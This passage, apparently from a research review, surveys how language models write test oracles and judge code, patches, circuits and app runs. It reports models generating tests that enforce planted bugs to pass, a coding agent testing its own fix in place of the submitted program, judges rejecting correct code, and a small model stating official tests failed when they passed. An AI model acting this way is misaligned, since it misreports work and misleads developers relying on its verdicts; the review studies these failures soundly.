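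*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) also suggests that information about the bug can make a large difference. Model-written tests that drew on context the researchers retrieved for the task caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while general-purpose tests by developers caught 17%. The developers' tests were not aimed at those particular bugs, so the gap isn't evidence that models write better tests than people.

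### What happens after a faulty change

Charoosaei and colleagues studied what happens to a wrong test once it is in a project, which none of the studies above shows. They followed such tests through the history of three large Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They used 145 pull requests, sets of changes that a developer proposes to merge into the shared code. All 145 had been merged, so the researchers treated the merged version as correct and planted faults in it.

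The researchers began with 60,780 mutants of the functions that the pull requests had changed, and of neighbouring methods. They removed those that the project's own tests caught, since developers would have noticed them before merging. To make sure the rest were real faults, they gave a model both the original and the mutated function, and kept the mutant only if the model could write a test in eight attempts or fewer that told the two apart. That left about 17,500 mutants.

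Claude Haiku 4.5 then played the part of a developer's test generator. For each mutant it saw the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it, and the difference between the two, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to produce a test that passed and that covered the changed lines. The researchers ran the resulting 16,416 tests on the faulty and correct versions and found this:

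| Class of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones, and 92 of the 145 pull requests had at least one fault-enforcing test. The rates varied a lot between pull requests, and the 95% interval for SciPy's 16.9% runs from 8.4% to 26.2%, but fault-enforcing tests were clearly more common in all three projects.

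The usual loop would do worse than the figures in the table. The researchers kept tests that still failed after six turns so that they could classify them. An ordinary tool would have discarded those and kept only the tests that passed. Of the passing tests, about 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas were fault-enforcing, and none were fault-revealing.

### An inverted check

One example comes from a SciPy pull request with code that checks whether an optimizer (a routine that searches for the best values) is missing. The planted fault inverts the check. This miniature, which is not SciPy's actual code, has the same kind of fault:

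```python
def fit(data, optimizer=None):
    if optimizer is not None:   # should be: is None
        optimizer = default_optimizer
    return optimizer(data)
```

In the correct version, `fit([1, 2, 3])` has no optimizer, so the function uses the default one and returns a result. In the faulty version, the function skips that step. It then tries to call None as if it were a function, and Python raises a TypeError. The generated test for SciPy asserted that the default call raises an error. For the miniature, that test would be:

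```python
def test_fit_default():
    with pytest.raises(TypeError):
        fit([1, 2, 3])
```

The `pytest.raises` line makes the test pass only if the code below it raises that error. The test passes on the faulty code and covers the changed lines, so the tool accepts it. Once someone removes the word "not", the call works, so the test fails.

A reviewer who glanced at this test might well object, because an argument with a default value should be optional. But neither the passing result nor the coverage report gives any reason to look. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an exception, as this one did, depending on the project, compared with 3–9% of the fault-revealing tests. Even among the tests that didn't expect one, fault-enforcing tests were 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as fault-revealing ones.

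### How long the wrong tests last

The researchers next applied each fault and its fault-enforcing test to every later version of the project in the study, following 2,480 such pairs through up to 49 pull requests. By the end, 85.5% of the tests in SciPy, 82.8% in Qiskit and 90.9% in pandas still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. In nearly all the other cases, someone had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven tests ever came to detect their fault, all in pandas, because changes elsewhere happened to make the faulty code crash.

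The project developers' own tests helped somewhat. At least one later failed on the planted fault in 36.3% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6.1% of the Qiskit cases and 7.6% of the pandas cases. In a harsher simulation, the researchers let up to 24 faults build up in the same code. At the end, generated tests still enforced 83–92% of the faults, and developers' tests had individually caught 14–30%.

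The simulation put the fault back into each new version, and nobody in it reported a bug, fixed one or edited a generated test. Under those conditions a test will usually keep giving the same result until someone rewrites the code, so the persistence figures mostly measure how rarely that happened over a median of four to nine months. They don't show how long such a test would survive in a project whose users report bugs. The low catch rates in Qiskit and pandas are more informative, because they show that a team can't count on its other tests to contradict the wrong one.

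### How far to trust the figures

The 8.4–16.9% is the share of fault-enforcing tests among tests for code that already has a fault the project's own tests miss. The share could be much lower in an ordinary project, where most changes may be fine. For example, if one change in twenty has such a fault and the tool writes one test per change, about one test in 120 to 240 would be fault-enforcing. Though few, these tests would all be for code with faults that the project's own tests miss.

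The faults were artificial, created by mutation operators. These operators make small slips, such as a reversed comparison or a changed constant, but few of the deeper mistakes that people make in numerical algorithms. Charoosaei and colleagues found that many of the faults the tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic, so the fault-revealing rate could be lower for real bugs. The exact rates may not carry over to other projects, but the work on Defects4J makes it unlikely that the effect occurs only with mutants.

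All the tests came from one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger model might notice more faults, but the researchers suspect it might instead be better at following the instruction to produce a passing test. They tested neither possibility. Zhao's group found the effect in larger models from 2025, and none of the studies here tested the strongest models of late 2026. Better models could well make fewer of these mistakes, but a rule that accepts only passing tests would still reject any test that reveals a fault.

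The simulated developer accepted every test without reading it, so the study measures what happens with no review, not how many fault-enforcing tests a reviewer would catch. It also can't separate the effect of the faulty code in the prompt from that of the acceptance rule, because both were present throughout. Konstantinou and colleagues' follow-up shows that faulty code in the prompt does damage even without the acceptance rule, but how much each contributes in a large project is still unknown.

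### Changes to the procedure

The simplest change is to write the tests first. If a requirement or task description exists, the model can write the expected results from it in a fresh conversation, before it is given the code. It may still need some project details to make the tests run, such as function names and how to create the objects those functions take. A tool can supply these without the body of the function under test. If there is no description, the model can draft a docstring, and a person can correct it before the tool generates any tests. Correcting the docstring is likely to be quicker than checking dozens of assertions, and a mistake in it could affect all of them.

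During repair, the tool can let the model fix imports, set-up code and compilation errors, but it should not let the model change an expected value just because the program produced a different one. When an assertion fails, the tool can report the failure as a possible bug, as Meta does with its tests that are meant to fail.

In the SciPy, Qiskit and pandas results, the tests that still failed after six turns included about six to eight invalid ones for each one that revealed a fault. Nearly all the invalid tests ran normally before failing, so checking for import errors would not have filtered them out. These results are for faulty code, and every test that fails on correct code is a false alarm. A team that reports all failures will therefore need some way to sort them, or developers will spend time dismissing most of them.

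Someone still has to confirm the expected values of the tests that pass. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend comparing them with the specification or the pull request's description, not with the program's output, which agrees with a fault-enforcing test by definition. If reviewers don't have time to check every test, they can reasonably start with those that expect an exception from an ordinary call. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* concluded that tests written from a description need this check too.

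Coverage can't replace this check. Between 41% and 70% of the tests in the three Python projects were weak, meaning they ran the changed lines but didn't distinguish the faulty code from the correct code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also warns that coverage of buggy code doesn't necessarily indicate whether the tests will detect the bug.

Teams that deliberately record current behaviour in tests, for instance before refactoring, should label those tests. Anyone who later sees one fail will then know that its expected value came from the old code and that no one has confirmed it is correct.

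## Having a model give the verdict itself

Confirming expected values takes time, so a team may prefer to ask a model directly whether the code is right. The model's error rate and the kind of error it makes depend a lot on what it has to read. Models have mostly erred by rejecting correct code when judging short programs against a written requirement, but they have often accepted incorrect patches to large projects.

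### Short programs and a written requirement

Jin and Chen used 737 pairs of short Python programs from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each pair consisted of a program that was supposed to meet a requirement and a buggy program for the same requirement. Five models judged each program separately, without running it, under three prompts. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no, the next also asked for a short explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

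The longest prompt, which asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict, made false rejections more common for every model tested. GPT-4o, for example, rejected 43 of the 164 correct HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict, and 120 with the longest prompt. The number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations of false rejections by the main reason given. Of these, 48% claimed in general terms that the logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on an unstated requirement. For example, a model might reject a correct isLeapYear because it doesn't raise an error on negative years. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

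GPT-4o gave explanations that contradicted its verdict 61 times, nearly always by rejecting code it had described as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 147 times, mostly by accepting code while describing a defect in it. A pipeline that uses only the yes-or-no verdict would miss these contradictions.

The five models were fairly old by the time the study appeared in March 2026. In November, Farrag repeated it with six newer ones, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and added Java programs. Farrag also found that some of the "correct" programs were defective, so the rates depend on which labels one uses:

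| | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, with explanation and fix | False acceptance, verdict only | False acceptance, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Farrag, original programs and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Farrag, without programs that failed a first check of the labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Farrag, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

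The top two rows use the same programs and scoring, and the newer models made about a third as many false rejections. Better models are the obvious explanation, but the settings and how the models were accessed also changed. The bottom row is the best estimate of how these six models perform on short programs. It may be slightly too favourable, because Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. The bottom row also counts programs as defective if they fail only at a numeric limit, such as the largest integer Java can store. If these programs are counted as correct, the false rejection rate is 5.0% when the model gives only a verdict and 8.7% when it also gives an explanation and fix.

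The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. In the third row, when models were asked only for a verdict, their false rejection rate ranged from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna. Also asking for an explanation and a fix raised the rate by 2.6 to 8.3 percentage points.

### What the explanation and the fix are worth

Despite the extra false alarms, the explanations and fixes give a developer something to check. When Farrag's models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93% of their fixes passed the task's tests, or 85% on the two strictest sets of tests. Other models graded the explanations and judged that 99.5% identified the planted fault. Jin and Chen's models did worse on a different measure, naming the right category of bug only 38–75% of the time, though they usually described the symptom correctly.

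Fixes to code that was already correct are riskier. After Farrag removed the programs that turned out to be defective, 35 of the 121 remaining fixes (29%) failed the tests or did not run. A team that applied every suggested fix automatically would therefore break some working code.

Jin and Chen proposed using the model's proposed fix to catch false rejections. Their filter runs the original program and the fix on the task's tests and on extra generated inputs. It overrules the rejection if both pass and always give the same output, since the fix was then unnecessary, or if the original passes and the fix fails. In their study, this cut the average false rejection rate from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP.

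The filter had less to correct with the newer models. In Farrag's test, it lowered false rejection from 12.5% to 8.6% on the Python programs but raised false acceptance from 0.8% to 1.2%. The filter also needs tests that cover the behaviour in question, and a project may have none for a new feature.

### Reasons before verdicts

Hardware engineers have a similar problem with Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, gave 12 models 114 pairs of Verilog modules, showing them one module at a time with its specification. Mahmud used simulation to confirm that one module in each pair passed its tests and the other failed. Most of the buggy modules were real mistakes by language models that had tried to write the circuit. These six models show the range of results:

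| Model | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

All the models except Llama missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. GPT-4.1's low miss rate is weaker evidence that it can recognize bugs, because it also rejected most of the correct modules. Mahmud checked the explanations and found that 94% of correct rejections across all the models cited the real defect. But GPT-4.1 justified eight or nine of its correct rejections with false technical claims, and Llama correctly explained only 41% of the buggy modules although it rejected 74% of them.

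Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict before the reason. In 15 responses, the model gave a verdict, worked through the logic and then reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for example, called a module correct and then explained that it computed the wrong logical operation. When Mahmud put the reason first and told the models to trace the circuit step by step, all 15 verdicts were correct. Accuracy rose by 11 to 16 percentage points for three models that normally gave short answers, mostly because they rejected fewer correct modules.

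Mahmud tested the changes separately on those three models to find out which one mattered. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the circuit after giving the verdict lowered accuracy by 1 point.

Jin and Chen's longer prompts also ask for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't inform the verdict. This probably helps explain why the explanations did not improve the verdicts, but it doesn't explain why rejections became more common. Consistent with a suggestion of Farrag's, models may be going along with the premise that there is something to fix.

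Mahmud asked each of three models five times and took its majority answer, but accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, because about 93% of the modules got the same answer every time. Rejections of correct code may be less stable than verdicts in general. When Farrag's models judged programs a second time, they reversed 28 of their 167 initial rejections of correct programs. Asking for a second verdict only on rejections might therefore remove some false alarms, but neither study tested this.

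Mahmud also compared real bugs with mutants of the same 42 circuits. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). A mutant usually changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's own mistake is in code that looks plausible throughout. Many of the faults in Jin and Chen's programs were also planted, so the 1% false acceptance rate in Farrag's study may be too low for bugs that arise naturally.

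### Patches that leave something out

A short program can be read in full, but a patch to a large project shows only what someone changed, and the fault is often something they failed to change. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, studied 154 attempts by a GPT-5.4 coding agent to resolve real issues in ten open-source Python projects. Official tests hidden from the agent showed that 101 attempts were defective. The agent had left out part of the required behaviour in 76 of these, broken something that used to work in 9, and changed no code in 16.

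One issue concerned Django, a framework for building websites. Django has a database filter called `__isnull`, which should accept only True or False. The agent added a check that works like this simplified version:

```python
def check_isnull(value):
    if value not in (True, False):
        raise ValueError("expected True or False")
```

The function wrongly accepts the integer 1, because `1 == True` in Python and so `1 in (True, False)` is true. The patch therefore failed the official test. A type check such as `isinstance(value, bool)` would have rejected the integer. The code looks right, and the agent also added a test. To notice the fault, a reviewer has to think of the integer 1, which appears nowhere in the patch.

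Guo and colleagues tested six model reviewers, which could accept a patch, reject it or answer "uncertain". Given only the issue and the patch, the smallest reviewer, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted all nine incomplete patches in a trial set. GPT-4.1 caught 27% of defects. Both rejected almost no good patches, only because they accepted nearly everything. Adding the full record of the agent's work did not solve the problem. That record is long and contains plausible steps and a confident summary even when something is missing.

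The researchers then used software to organise the evidence for each patch. It listed the changed code, matched it to the requirements, and added warnings and possible gaps. Nothing checked whether these notes were true. In the trial set, GPT-4.1 now caught 91% of the defective patches but also rejected 86% of the good ones.

One of these notes shows why. It warned that a patch to a PHP tool edited test files and touched code mentioned in another warning, but the patch was correct. A warning like this applies to good and bad patches alike, so it makes a reviewer stricter but no better at telling them apart.

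A true note works much better. The researchers removed a piece of logic from 15 correct patches and told the reviewers exactly what was missing. The share of these patches caught rose from 53% to 100% for GPT-4.1 and from 7% to 100% for Llama 3.1 8B. Even a small model can use the right hint, but in a real review a person or tool would first have to find what is missing.

### Results from official tests

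Next, Guo and colleagues gave the reviewers the results of the official tests. For each reviewer they chose between two formats, with or without the unchecked warnings, using the 32 patches in the trial set. They then evaluated that choice on the other 122 patches:

| Reviewer | Defects caught, unchecked notes | Good patches rejected, unchecked notes | Defects caught, official tests | Good patches rejected, official tests |
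|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

Most of the six model reviewers rejected good patches about as often as bad ones when they were given unchecked notes. With official results, five of the six rejected fewer good patches and more bad ones, and GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 made no errors. Larger models weren't consistently better.

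The reviewer could get perfect scores mostly by repeating the results of the official tests, because those same tests decided which patches counted as defective. The experiment therefore shows what a model could do if a decisive check already existed, which is why Guo and colleagues call it an upper bound.

Some models rejected good patches even when they had the test results. The two Qwen 2.5 models, which also received the unchecked warnings, did so, while the four reviewers that received the results without those warnings rejected none. In another set of 61 correct patches, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 10, explaining that the official tests had failed when the evidence showed they had passed. Guo and colleagues recommend letting ordinary software act on a clear test result instead of asking a small model to interpret it.

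### The fail-first rule

Outside a benchmark there are no official tests for a new patch, so a model has to write one. Guo and colleagues keep a generated test only if it first fails on the unpatched code:

1. A model reads the issue and the patch and writes a test for the requested behaviour.
2. Software runs the test on the old code. If the test passes, or fails because of a set-up problem, the software discards it.
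3. If the test failed because the requested behaviour was missing, the software runs it again on the patched code.

The fail-first rule keeps a test only if it fails on the old code. This is the reverse of the rule in most test generators, which keep a test only if it passes on the current code. A test that records the bug as correct behaviour passes on the old code, so the fail-first rule removes it.

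Suppose someone reports that `isLeapYear` returns True for 1900. The test `assert isLeapYear(1900) == False` fails on the old code, so the software keeps the test. If the test still fails after the patch, the patch hasn't fixed the reported problem. If it passes, the patch could still be wrong. For example, changing the function to `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` passes this test, but the function now returns False for 2000, which was a leap year.

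The researchers found the same weakness in a real Django patch. The generated test failed on the old code and passed on the new code, but it covered only part of the required behaviour, and the patch failed the official tests. Other generated tests were too strict and failed even on the developers' own fix.

Guo and colleagues combined several checks to see how well this works without official tests. Their system first rejects any submission that changes no code, then any patch that introduces an error that can be found by static analysis, which examines code without running it. It then tries a generated test, accepting the patch if the test passes and rejecting it if it fails. Llama 3.1 8B judges whatever remains and can answer "uncertain".

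On 121 GPT-5.4 patches the researchers had set aside, the system caught 76% of the defective ones and rejected 66% of the good ones. On 59 patches by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 80% and 67%. Both results are only a little better than rejecting patches at random. The simple checks settled 36 of the 121 cases. Llama decided the other 85 and made 19 of the system's 21 false rejections.

Rejecting a patch when a generated test failed on the patched code was right 82% of the time, but accepting a patch when the test passed was right only 30% of the time. Guo and colleagues conclude that a failure can support rejecting a patch, but one pass can't establish that the patch is correct.

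The difference makes sense, but both percentages rest on few cases. Excluding the submissions with no code changes, static analysis or a generated test could have settled at most 22 patches. About 70% of the patches that changed any code were defective, so 82% is only moderately better than that base rate, and a pass gave the researchers almost no information. In a project where most patches are good, accepting a patch after a pass would be right more often, mainly because there would be fewer bad patches to accept by mistake.

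### Stronger models

Guo's reviewers were small or older models. On short programs, stronger models from the same families do better. When Farrag asked for an explanation and fix, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, and Qwen 3.8 Flash 18.4%. These figures use the labels from before the final correction, so some of the rejections were justified.

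A strong model with permission to run code can still be too strict. Farrag had OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 HumanEval programs. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy ones but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%, again before the final correction). In 168 of the 171 reviews where it issued commands, it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, which doesn't show whether the original had a fault. A team using such an agent could require it to run the submitted program on the input that supposedly breaks it.

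Large projects are harder even for strong models. In *Agentic Interpretation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether patches would pass their tests. The models could search the project and read the patch and tests, but could not run anything.

Such judges are attractive because each test run may require building the whole project first, and training a coding agent can involve about 100,000 patches. *Dockerless* (2026) describes a judge that ranked 16,000 coding-agent runs without building the projects, so that developers could train on the 4,000 it ranked highest.

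He and colleagues used 128 patches from a benchmark called SWE-bench-Live and 200 from a harder one, DeepSWE. In each set, half of the patches passed their tests. The published scores imply roughly the following errors, counting a missing verdict as an error:

| Model | SWE-bench-Live: bad patches not rejected (of 64) | SWE-bench-Live: good patches not accepted (of 64) | DeepSWE: bad patches not rejected (of 100) | DeepSWE: good patches not accepted (of 100) |
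|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35 | 4 | 60 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with checked records | 29 | 9 | 53 | 5 |
| GLM-5 | 54 | 4 | 94 | 9 |
| GLM-5 with checked records | 36 | 12 | 90 | 9 |

Opus 4.8 was right about 70% of the time on SWE-bench-Live and 66% on DeepSWE, where guessing would give 50%. Nearly all its errors were false acceptances, the opposite of what happened with short programs. This is probably because a model can analyze most of a ten-line function and will reject it if anything looks doubtful, whereas in a large project the line that reveals the error may be in a file the model never opened.

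The "checked records" build on *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), which has the model fill in a form with its premises, a trace of each test and a conclusion. He et al. added software that checks the form. For example, each analysis must cite a line of code that exists, and the model can't accept a patch after recording that one of its tests would fail. The software doesn't check whether the cited line supports the claim.

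On SWE-bench-Live, GLM-5 rejected nearly three times as many bad patches with the records as without them. The gain for Opus 4.8 was much smaller, and the researchers don't claim that the records helped it.

These patches were unusually difficult to judge. Many came from tasks on which some attempts had passed and others had failed, and each DeepSWE pair consisted of two attempts by the same agent at the same task. A judge might do better on an ordinary mix of patches, and Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model. Still, a judge that accepts more than half of the bad patches here is poorly suited to approving changes to a large project on its own.

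### Judging what a program did

Judging one run of a program is easier for a model than judging all the ways the code might run. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) compared the two approaches for security. One model wrote small attacks on a program, software ran them in isolation, and a judge decided whether the recorded behaviour broke a security requirement. GPT-5.2 was right 88% of the time when it judged these records, compared with 61% when it judged the source code. Judging the source code also cost more. But a record that shows no violation covers only the attacks the model wrote.

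He and colleagues went further and required the model to reproduce the fault. GLM-5 received static-analysis warnings about places where a Java program might crash, and had to write an input that caused the crash. Software ran the input and accepted it only if the program crashed at the right place. On 142 pairs of faulty and repaired programs, GLM-5 reproduced every fault. It also tried to crash 138 of the repaired programs, and the software rejected every attempt.

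The same model, GLM-5, missed most of the bad patches when it could only read. The tasks differ, since here static analysis had already flagged a suspicious line, but the result shows how an external check can make up for a judge's mistakes. In real Java projects, GLM-5 reproduced 293 of 475 suspected crashes. The other 182 remain undecided, because failing to cause a crash doesn't show that the code is safe.

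A model judge can also be useful for finding bugs if most of the bugs it reports are real. *LogicHunter* (2026) describes an agent that judges possible bugs in three frameworks for building AI agents. Its precision, the share of reported bugs that were real, was 91%. The tool found 40 previously unknown bugs, and developers confirmed 30 of them. Precision doesn't measure how many bugs the judge missed, so this result doesn't justify letting it approve code.

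### Screens and running apps

For visual interfaces, the judge is often given only screenshots. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested this setup on computer-use agents, which operate apps by clicking and typing. After each run, a judge had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. This differs slightly from testing an app for bugs, but both require judging whether the app ended up in the right state.

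The study compared a model that looked at the screen with a system, also called VeriCUA, that inspects the app and writes checks for the particular task. VeriCUA can decline to answer, and the table counts that as a rejection:

| Environment and judge | Failed tasks accepted | Completed tasks rejected | Cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, from the screen | 15.4% | 30.3% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld, VeriCUA | 7.7% | 12.1% | 82% |
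| OSWorld, from the screen | 27.9% | 25.0% | 100% |
| OSWorld, VeriCUA | 13.9% | 28.7% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard, from the screen | 24.8% | 40.0% | 100% |

The screen judge often made both kinds of error. In OSWorld, a set of tasks on desktop computers, it accepted more than a quarter of the failures. A screen may show a message that a file has been saved, but not whether the file has the right contents. In both environments where the table shows both methods, inspecting the app halved the share of failures that the judge accepted. But VeriCUA left about a fifth of the cases undecided, and a team would have to pass those to a person.

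People can disagree about what a screen shows too, so the reference labels are less certain than the result of a unit test. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 website tasks that appeared to have succeeded and judged that 8 had failed. In one of the 8, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

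False alarms about an app's display often occur because the model has nothing to compare the screen with. *Spotting Setting-Related UI Display Bugs in Android Apps* (2026) asked models to find display faults that appear after a user changes a system setting. The models saw only the screen after the change, so they sometimes mistook intentional parts of the layout, which had looked the same before, for faults. A tester can also give the model a screenshot from before the change. The model can then base its verdict partly on the app's earlier behaviour, which a person can also inspect, and less on assumptions about how an app should look.

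## Checking the oracle and keeping it independent of the code's author

Every error rate for a model judge depends on labels that say which programs are correct. A team that sets up its own oracle needs such labels for its own code, whether the oracle is a set of assertions or a model judge. It can then test the oracle in four steps before relying on it:

1. Confirm that the assertions actually run.
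2. Run the oracle on several correct versions of the code, and count how many it rejects.
3. Run it on mutants and on real past bugs, and count how many it accepts.
4. Settle every disputed verdict by going back to the requirement.

For a model judge, the first step is to check what the model receives. In one of Farrag's experiments, the models were supposed to receive the results of running each program on the requirement's examples. These results were wrong or incomplete for 389 of 1,036 programs, so Farrag had to correct them and repeat the reviews.

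### Assertions that never ran

MBPP is one of the collections of short Python programs that Jin and Chen used. Each of its released tests has this form (the leap-year values are only an illustration):

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(1900) == False
    assert candidate(2000) == True
    assert candidate(2024) == True
```

This code defines a function called `check` but never calls it with `check(isLeapYear)`, so Python never runs the assertions. Farrag found that, as a result, all 533 reference programs passed, and so did 252 buggy ones. The other buggy programs failed only because Python could not load them. When Farrag ran the assertions, no buggy programs passed, and 507 reference programs did.

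Tests that run can still check almost nothing. In QuixBugs, another of the collections, 35 of the 40 buggy programs passed the released tests. The hidden check was empty for 34 of the 40 tasks.

The quickest way to catch tests that don't check a function's result is to break the function on purpose. For example, a team can replace `isLeapYear` with a function that always returns None and see whether the tests still pass.

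The software that reads the test results can also be at fault. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how researchers decide whether a patch is correct. One of them, UTBoost, repaired the program that reads test logs for SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects. The repair alone changed the recorded outcome of 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified, the best-known subset.

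### Correct programs that fail

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and three software experts had screened each one for unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many unfair tests remained. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4%:

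- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation detail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the task description didn't mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The original developers chose that name, but it isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails with an import error. In another task, the tests cover all three issues that the original change fixed, but the description includes only one.

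OpenAI chose these tasks because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole collection. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the 500 even if all the others are fine.

The usual check on a coding task's tests is that they fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix. This check can't catch a test that requires incidental details of that fix, because it uses only one correct version. To find such tests, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, had coding agents write alternative fixes for tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection used to train such agents. Two models first flagged assertions that seemed to require something the issue didn't mention. An agent then wrote a fix that followed the issue but differed in that detail, and the researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected it. They found errors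 in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%).

Models also judged whether each alternative fix was reasonable, so the 55% is somewhat uncertain. Two people checked 45 of the flagged assertions without knowing the models' verdicts, and both agreed with the models on 33.

In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. If every attempt at a task fails the same test, the test itself is worth checking. A team can also use Zhang and colleagues' method on a small scale, having a model write two or three correct solutions that are organised differently and running the tests on all of them.

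### A mutation example

The next step is to find out which faults the oracle notices. The table shows six mutants of this correct function:

```python
def isLeapYear(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The tests consist of two assertions, that 1900 gives False and that 2024 gives True.

| | Mutant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `year % 4 == 0` | Killed by 1900 |
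| 2 | `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` | Survives |
| 3 | `year % 4 == 0 and year % 400 == 0` | Killed by 2024 |
| 4 | `year % 4 == 0 or (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)` | Killed by 1900 |
| 5 | `year % 2 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)` | Survives |
| 6 | `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 <= 0)` | Survives |

The tests kill three of the six mutants, a mutation score of 50%. Two of the survivors show which assertions are missing. Asserting that 2000 gives True kills mutant 2, and asserting that 2022 gives False kills mutant 5. No test can kill mutant 6, which testers call an equivalent mutant, because in Python a remainder after division by 400 is never negative, so `<= 0` means the same as `== 0`. With four assertions, the tests kill all five mutants that behave differently from the original code.

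A test that only checks that `isLeapYear(1900)` returns True or False gives the same line coverage but kills none of the six.

Each assertion has to be run on the correct versions of the code before the mutants. The wrong assertion `isLeapYear(1900) == True` fails on mutants 2, 3, 5 and 6, so it appears to kill four of the six, more than the two correct assertions do together. But it also fails on the correct function, so a single run there shows that the assertion is wrong.

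In real projects, someone has to check which surviving mutants are equivalent to the original code. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, built tests for 224 programming problems and refined them by hand where necessary. The average mutation score was still only 86%, partly because some mutants did not change the program's observable behavior.

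The team can use the same mutants to test a model judge. They show the judge mutants and correct versions one at a time, in random order, and count how many mutants it accepts and how many correct versions it rejects.

### Past bugs

Mutants tend to be easier to catch than real bugs, as Mahmud found when models judged circuits. A project's history is a good source of real bugs. For each past fix, the oracle should reject the code from just before the fix and accept the code from just after it.

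Checking a test against only the old code and its fix is not enough. Wu and colleagues' SWEPatchTest study ran model-written tests on many patches for each of 619 tasks. In the best setup, the tests failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix for 59% of the tasks. They also classified all the other sampled patches correctly for only 9% of the tasks. A team that has kept rejected or reverted patches can use those as further examples of wrong code.

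Weak tests also affected SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI first recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes could pass.

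### Settling disputed verdicts

When an oracle rejects a program that is supposed to be correct, either one could be wrong. Farrag examined 135 reference programs that at least one model had rejected when asked for an explanation and a fix. At least 77 were defective, and in another 29 cases the requirement was ambiguous. Farrag found no defect in 23.

Farrag judged these cases against the written requirement rather than another program's output. That was sensible, because in one case a reference program from a stricter set of tests had the same defect as the program it was meant to check.

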